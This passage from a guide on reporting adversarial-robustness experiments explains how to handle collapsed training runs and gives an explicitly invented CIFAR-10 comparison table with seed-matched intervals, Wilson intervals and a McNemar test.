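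A figure should show collapsed runs with their own symbol and give their count, and its caption should define a collapse. The mean and standard deviation should cover only the other runs. Lysikova and colleagues mark their four collapsed runs in bold in a table of results for every seed. Their summary rows include those runs, but a reader can recalculate the summaries without them.

### A filled-in reporting table

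The table below shows an invented comparison on CIFAR-10. The developer trained each method with six seeds, and one run of the new method collapsed. The averages use the five seeds on which both methods produced a robust network, so they apply only to runs that do not collapse.

The new method gains about as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy, so neither method is better on both measures. The gain in robust accuracy is consistent across the five seeds, but the interval is about twice as wide when it also allows for the choice of test images. The McNemar result for seed 1 shows that a single pair of networks would not have settled the matter. One collapse in six runs is too little evidence to tell whether the new method is less stable.

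| | Baseline | New method | Difference (new − baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, attacker has the full model | Same | |
| Attack | AutoAttack, standard settings, one attack seed | Same | |
| Test examples | 10,000 | Same 10,000 | |
| Checkpoint | Highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images | Same | |
| Collapsed runs (*R* below 10%), 95% Wilson interval | 0 of 6 (0% to 39%) | 1 of 6 (3% to 56%) | Too few runs to compare |
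| Clean accuracy, mean ± standard deviation over 5 seeds | 82.28 ± 0.24% | 81.70 ± 0.29% | −0.58 points |
| 95% seed-matched interval | | | −0.68 to −0.48 |
| Robust accuracy, mean ± standard deviation over 5 seeds | 50.38 ± 0.19% | 51.00 ± 0.27% | +0.62 points |
| Range over 5 seeds | 50.1% to 50.6% | 50.6% to 51.3% | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| 95% seed-matched interval (main comparison) | | | +0.38 to +0.86 |
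| 95% bootstrap interval over seeds and examples | | | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Attack success rate, calculated per run, mean ± standard deviation | 38.77 ± 0.38% | 37.57 ± 0.55% | −1.19 points |
| 95% seed-matched interval | | | −1.56 to −0.83 |
| Images that only one network gets right under attack, seed 1 | 470 | 530 | McNemar p = 0.06 |
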